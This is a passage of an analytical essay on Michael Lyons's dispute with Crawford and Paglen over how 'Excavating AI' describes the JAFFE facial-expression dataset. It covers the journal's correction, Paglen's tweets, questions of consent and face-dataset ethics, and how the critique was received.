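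The most useful recent review for this dispute is *Faking It Isn't Making It*, by Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025). They separate three questions that psychologists have often confused: what faces people make when they feel an emotion, how accurately others can tell the feeling from the face, and how others interpret a face whatever the person feels. They conclude that some expressions accompany particular emotions more often than chance, but that the relationship is weak and variable. Posed pictures can help only with the question of interpretation, because there is no underlying emotion to check the answers against.

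This supports Crawford and Paglen's doubts about software that is claimed to detect feelings. It also supports Lyons's account of his experiment, which measured only how viewers interpreted the faces. Dawel and colleagues also worry that posed faces, like those in JAFFE, may be too unlike everyday faces to show how people interpret everyday ones. Lyons concedes that his project did not address this.

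Other findings are evidence against a universal code but are consistent with faces carrying information. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), researchers trained models to predict people's emotional experience from their facial movements. The correlation was 0.80 for a model trained and tested in Japan, but only 0.01 for a model trained in the United States and tested on Japanese faces. According to research discussed in *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025), people from different cultures who describe expressions in their own words agree on how pleasant and how aroused a face looks, but not on which emotion it shows. Lyons and his colleagues found the same two dimensions, pleasantness and arousal, in JAFFE.

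### The "straw man" charge

Lyons thinks Crawford and Paglen made a straw man of JAFFE for rhetorical effect, misrepresenting the dataset to make it easier to criticize. He notes that they offered no evidence for the assumptions they listed, some of which no psychologist would defend. He compares their version of JAFFE to Piltdown Man, a faked fossil of an early human.

The charge is sound where Crawford and Paglen attribute a purpose to the makers. They also made JAFFE look cruder than it is by leaving out the ratings and the README. But they called most of the assumptions "implicit", so Lyons cannot refute them just by showing that he never stated those assumptions. Some computer scientists do act on the view that Crawford and Paglen describe. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, write that researchers have typically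 treated emotion recognition as choosing one of six prototypical emotions, and they call this an oversimplification. Lyons suspects that most engineers who use JAFFE have never thought much about the psychology of emotion.

One of Lyons's weaker corrections is his objection to Crawford and Paglen calling the women "models", since KASRL's page for the dataset used the phrase "10 Japanese female models". *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset*, which appears to be a later version, uses "volunteers" instead. Lyons's claim about motive goes beyond the evidence, because careless reading and the dataset's later reputation would explain the same errors.

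Lyons suggests that Crawford and Paglen should have chosen a different target. He proposes either Barrett's own set of posed faces, which has emotion labels but no graded ratings, or the companies that sell emotion-recognition software, whose academic papers and patents are public. The companies would have been the better choice, because they make claims about real people's feelings and their customers act on the results.

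## How the authors, the journal and other dataset critics responded

In the year after Lyons posted his first critique, Crawford and Paglen republished their essay twice with the disputed passage on JAFFE almost unchanged. The Liverpool Biennial, a contemporary art festival, reprinted it in its journal *Stages* in March 2021. *AI & Society*, an academic journal from Springer Nature, published a version on 8 June in a special issue called "Ways of Machine Seeing". Both versions kept the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose.

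Lyons had asked Crawford and Paglen to stop using the JAFFE images, but he says some of the faces still appeared in the *AI & Society* article and on the journal's home page. An editor of the special issue told him that the article had been peer reviewed. Lyons doubts that the referees looked closely, because the text barely differed from the web essay. Good referees sometimes ask for few changes, but one who had checked the 1998 paper on JAFFE would have seen that its authors did not train a classifier.

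The two reprints are weaker evidence of wide approval than they may seem. Joasia Krysa, who co-edited the Biennial's issue, and Geoff Cox, who co-edited the special issue, also edit the DATA browser book series together, and the Biennial published its issue in partnership with that series. This isn't improper, but the essay was circulating among people who already knew each other's work.

### The complaint and Paglen's reply

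Lyons is the only source for what happened next inside Springer Nature. He contacted the publisher, which temporarily took the article off the journal's website while its research integrity team investigated. In August 2021, he says, the team decided to remove the JAFFE images. Lyons had written in July that the journal had "retracted" the article from its site, but that was the wrong word, because a retraction is permanent and the article was later restored.

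On 9 September, after the decision but before the journal had announced anything, Paglen posted two tweets about Lyons, which Lyons reproduces in "Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist", dated 20 September. Paglen called him a harasser and a phrenologist. He accused Lyons of preventing him from showing work, trying to shut down his publications and misrepresenting himself to Paglen's galleries. He also claimed Lyons wanted to "shut down critique of training data". Lyons says the tweets went to Paglen's 14,600 followers and to Lyons's employer.

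Lyons replied that he had asked Paglen, Crawford and their publishers to stop using the JAFFE images, and had contacted Paglen's galleries "a few times" to ask them to take the pictures off the internet. He said he always used his real name, pointed out that he had let the Milan exhibition run to its end, and denied that promoting his papers on Twitter was harassment. He also called Paglen's tweets a "strange tantrum".

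Lyons's own account supports some of Paglen's complaint. Lyons says he wrote to the galleries and that his complaint led the publisher to take an article offline for weeks or months. We can't judge whether his messages were courteous or relentless without seeing them. But as he describes them, his requests concerned photographs of ten women, and Crawford and Paglen could have granted those requests without giving up their criticism of training data.

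The word "phrenologist" is wrong because phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the shape of the skull, whereas Lyons and his colleagues asked viewers to rate expressions that volunteers had posed. Paglen was probably extending the essay's comparison between modern face datasets and nineteenth-century skull measurement. In the parts of the tweets that Lyons quotes, Paglen does not address consent or the description of JAFFE.

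### The correction

The journal published its notice on 23 November 2021 as Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021). It lists these changes:

- The editor-in-chief removed Figure 1 "due to copyright and consent concerns", along with the related references.
- Figure 2a, part of a figure showing examples from ImageNet, has a new version.
- The article no longer includes the sentence "explaining the authors' understanding of the intended purpose of the JAFFE dataset".
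- Crawford and Paglen add four clarifications. Three concern the sources of pictures from ImageNet, UTKFace and IBM, and the fourth concerns a misplaced reference to a figure.

If Lyons is right about the August decision, Figure 1 must have shown JAFFE faces, though the notice does not describe it. The best independent support for his complaint about consent is that an editor with no stake in JAFFE thought the problem serious enough to remove the figure. But the notice does not find that Crawford and Paglen wronged the women. It uses the cautious word "concerns" and mentions copyright in the same phrase.

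The deletion of the sentence is harder to interpret, because the notice gives no reason for it and does not call the sentence false. A journal is unlikely to delete a factual claim it thought the authors could support, so Lyons could fairly treat the deletion as a success. But he got no admission of error, and the notice does not mention his complaint.

The correction also left most of the passage unchanged. It lists no change to the claims that JAFFE assumes six emotions and a neutral state, or a fixed relationship between a woman's face and her feelings. JAFFE apparently remains the first worked example in a section called "Anatomy of a training set", so readers could still easily infer the purpose stated in the deleted sentence. The claims are also harder to check now, because the reference list on the journal's page for Crawford and Paglen's article has no entry for the 1998 paper on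 JAFFE. The editor probably removed the entry with the figure. The correction notice cites the paper but names only Lyons and Shigeru Akamatsu as authors, omitting Gyoba and Kamachi.

The journal was also inconsistent about faces. A figure of faces from UTKFace stayed in the article with a fuller credit, although nothing in the notice suggests that the people shown had agreed to appear. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that JAFFE's creator complained.

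### The versions still online

| Version | Sentence on JAFFE's purpose | JAFFE pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Web essay, as it stood in August 2026 | Present | No caption identifies one |
| Liverpool Biennial reprint, as it stood in March 2026 | Present | No caption identifies one, but the PDF links to samples on another site |
| *AI & Society* article, after the correction | Removed | Figure 1 removed |

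The table doesn't prove that the faces no longer appear in the first two versions, because a picture could appear without a caption. The link in the Biennial's PDF of Crawford and Paglen's essay leads to a figure on ResearchGate, an academic networking site, whose title describes it as samples from the JAFFE images.

The sentence is a clearer case. Crawford and Paglen still have it on their website with no correction beside it. A one-line note would warn readers and still preserve the web essay as a record of what they wrote in 2019, if that is how they regard it. The two uncorrected versions are also the easiest to get, because both are free, while the publisher has charged $39.95 for the corrected article.

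The dataset's website has changed more. KASRL's older page reported 60 raters, while *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset* reports 62.

The two tweets are the fullest known public reply from Crawford or Paglen. Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* came out in the spring of 2021, and that September Lyons was still complaining that neither she nor Paglen had dealt with the concerns in his first email. According to The Art Newspaper (2026), Paglen returns to ImageNet and its discriminatory categories in his 2026 book of essays, *How to See Like a Machine*. Collector Daily's long review, *Trevor Paglen, How to See Like a Machine*, goes through the book's argument without mentioning Lyons or JAFFE, though a reviewer could easily leave out a brief reply.

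### How other critics handle faces

Anyone who criticises a collection of faces has to decide how many of them to show. Crawford and Paglen covered the faces in one group of ImageNet pictures, and their argument still held. A reader doesn't need to see the face of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane to know that "snob" is an absurd label for her. Covering faces weakens such an argument more when the label names an expression, because the reader can't see the expression.

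An expression label can be criticised without showing photographs. Lyons's table of requested poses and viewers' ratings shows how badly the fear label fits, and it contains no faces. He does print some JAFFE pictures in the same paper to illustrate the ratings, but he warns in a footnote that they remain under the dataset's terms of use, whatever licence covers the rest of the text. When he documents what he considers misuse, he usually masks the faces, as he did with the tweets and a still from the Paris animation, though his caption to a photograph of the Milan display mentions no mask.

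The artist Adam Harvey and his collaborator Jules LaPlace investigated datasets mainly by tracing who had used them. As Harvey (2021) explains in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"*, they collected the research papers that cited a dataset, often hundreds, and read each one to decide whether its authors must have downloaded the images. They left out papers that mentioned the dataset only in passing and mapped the rest by their authors' institutions, which gives only an approximate location.

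In one case, Harvey and LaPlace found over 100 papers that had used Duke University's surveillance footage, more than 14 hours of video showing about 2,000 students walking between classes. More than twice as many citations came from China as from the United States, including some linked to the Chinese military and to companies that supplied technology for monitoring Uighurs. After they and the *Financial Times* reported this, the dataset's creator closed its website and apologised to the students. Stanford withdrew its café pictures after a similar investigation. Readers could follow these results, which came from citations and maps, without recognising any student.

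Harvey also avoids the problem in Crawford and Paglen's essay by deliberately not relying on what a dataset's makers intended, because uses change over time. He groups datasets by where the images came from. Applied to JAFFE, his method would have produced a long list of papers on classifying expressions, and no claim about why ten women posed in 1996. Grouping by origin would also have separated JAFFE from the Instagram selfies, the distinction Lyons accuses Crawford and Paglen of missing.

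Harvey's own practice with faces is mixed. He states in captions that he redacted the faces of students photographed secretly in Colorado and blurred 408 faces from MegaFace, a huge set of Flickr photos. His captions for stills from the Duke footage and the café webcam don't mention redaction or blurring.

MegaFace also shows how a copyright licence differs from consent. Lyons cites *Large image datasets* (2020), a paper by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, on this distinction. Every photograph in MegaFace had a Creative Commons licence, yet the dataset reached the founder of the face recognition company Clearview AI and police forces in Turkey and Denmark. Someone who licensed a family snapshot for reuse had hardly consented to this on behalf of everyone in it.

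Lyons recommends that artists read *Making AI Art Responsibly*, a field guide from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. He praises its advice on reusing image data and asks readers not to be put off by its informal style. The guide dates from September 2020, too late to inform either exhibition but well before the two reprints.

Writing about AI art in *Decentring Ethics*, a collection in the DATA browser series, Bartlett, Pfefferkorn and Sunde (2025) argue that laws and governance frameworks can't settle in advance what is ethical. They want artists to work it out in response to particular situations and relationships. They cite Nora Al-Badri's *Babylonian Vision* (2020) as evidence that openness is not always the ethical choice. Al-Badri trained an image-generating program for the work and kept her source material obscure to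 protect herself from copyright claims by museums.

That approach differs sharply from that of Lyons, who calls informed consent "non-negotiable". It offers only weak support for an argument Crawford and Paglen could make, that a public exhibition about surveillance justified departing from a dataset's terms. Al-Badri was guarding against institutions with lawyers, while the women in JAFFE were private individuals who had done some researchers a favour. An artist who started from the particular situation and the people in it would have had good reason to contact them. The collection also includes a chapter by Solange Glasser and colleagues on consent and the use of biometric data in artistic performance, so its editors have not dismissed the subject.

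### The reception of the critique

Lyons acknowledges that humanities scholars have mostly received "Excavating AI" well. Some time after the correction, the journal's page showed 44 citations of the journal version alone.

*Patterns of Discrimination* (Mossin, 2021), a master's thesis in art history at the University of Bergen, shows how the account of JAFFE could change as others repeated it. Mossin visited the Milan exhibition in February 2020 and describes it carefully. She writes that JAFFE's makers created it "to train algorithms to recognize facial expressions", then asks why these researchers think there are only six emotions plus a neutral state. Crawford and Paglen had called that assumption implicit in the dataset, but Mossin presents it as the researchers' belief. At the end of her discussion of the essay's datasets, she describes the photographs as scraped from the internet without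 the knowledge of the people in them, which is wrong for JAFFE. The thesis also reproduces her photograph of the FERET portraits on the gallery wall, so the exhibition led to those portraits being circulated further.

This is one student's thesis, and it discusses JAFFE only briefly. But it was finished in spring 2021, months after Lyons posted his first paper, and it contains the mistakes he had warned about.

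Lyons attributes the essay's success partly to readers' biases. He suggests that people sceptical of AI were inclined to believe it, that Crawford and Paglen's fame protected them, and that a good story distracted readers from the weak points. He offers no evidence about actual readers. He also gives a more mundane explanation, which is sufficient and more convincing than his list of biases. Few people look up the documentation of a dataset that takes up a few paragraphs in an essay mostly about ImageNet.

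Lyons's critique has had far less visible influence than the essay. In September 2021 he wrote that many readers had told him it improved their understanding of consent and the reuse of data, but he named none of them. It is hard to find other scholars who build on his argument. Some of the work most likely to do so appeared too early. Prabhu and Birhane posted their paper in June 2020, before he had published anything on the dispute, and the Partnership on AI's guide came out in the same month as his first paper. Crawford and Paglen's article came later, but its reference list doesn't include his critique.
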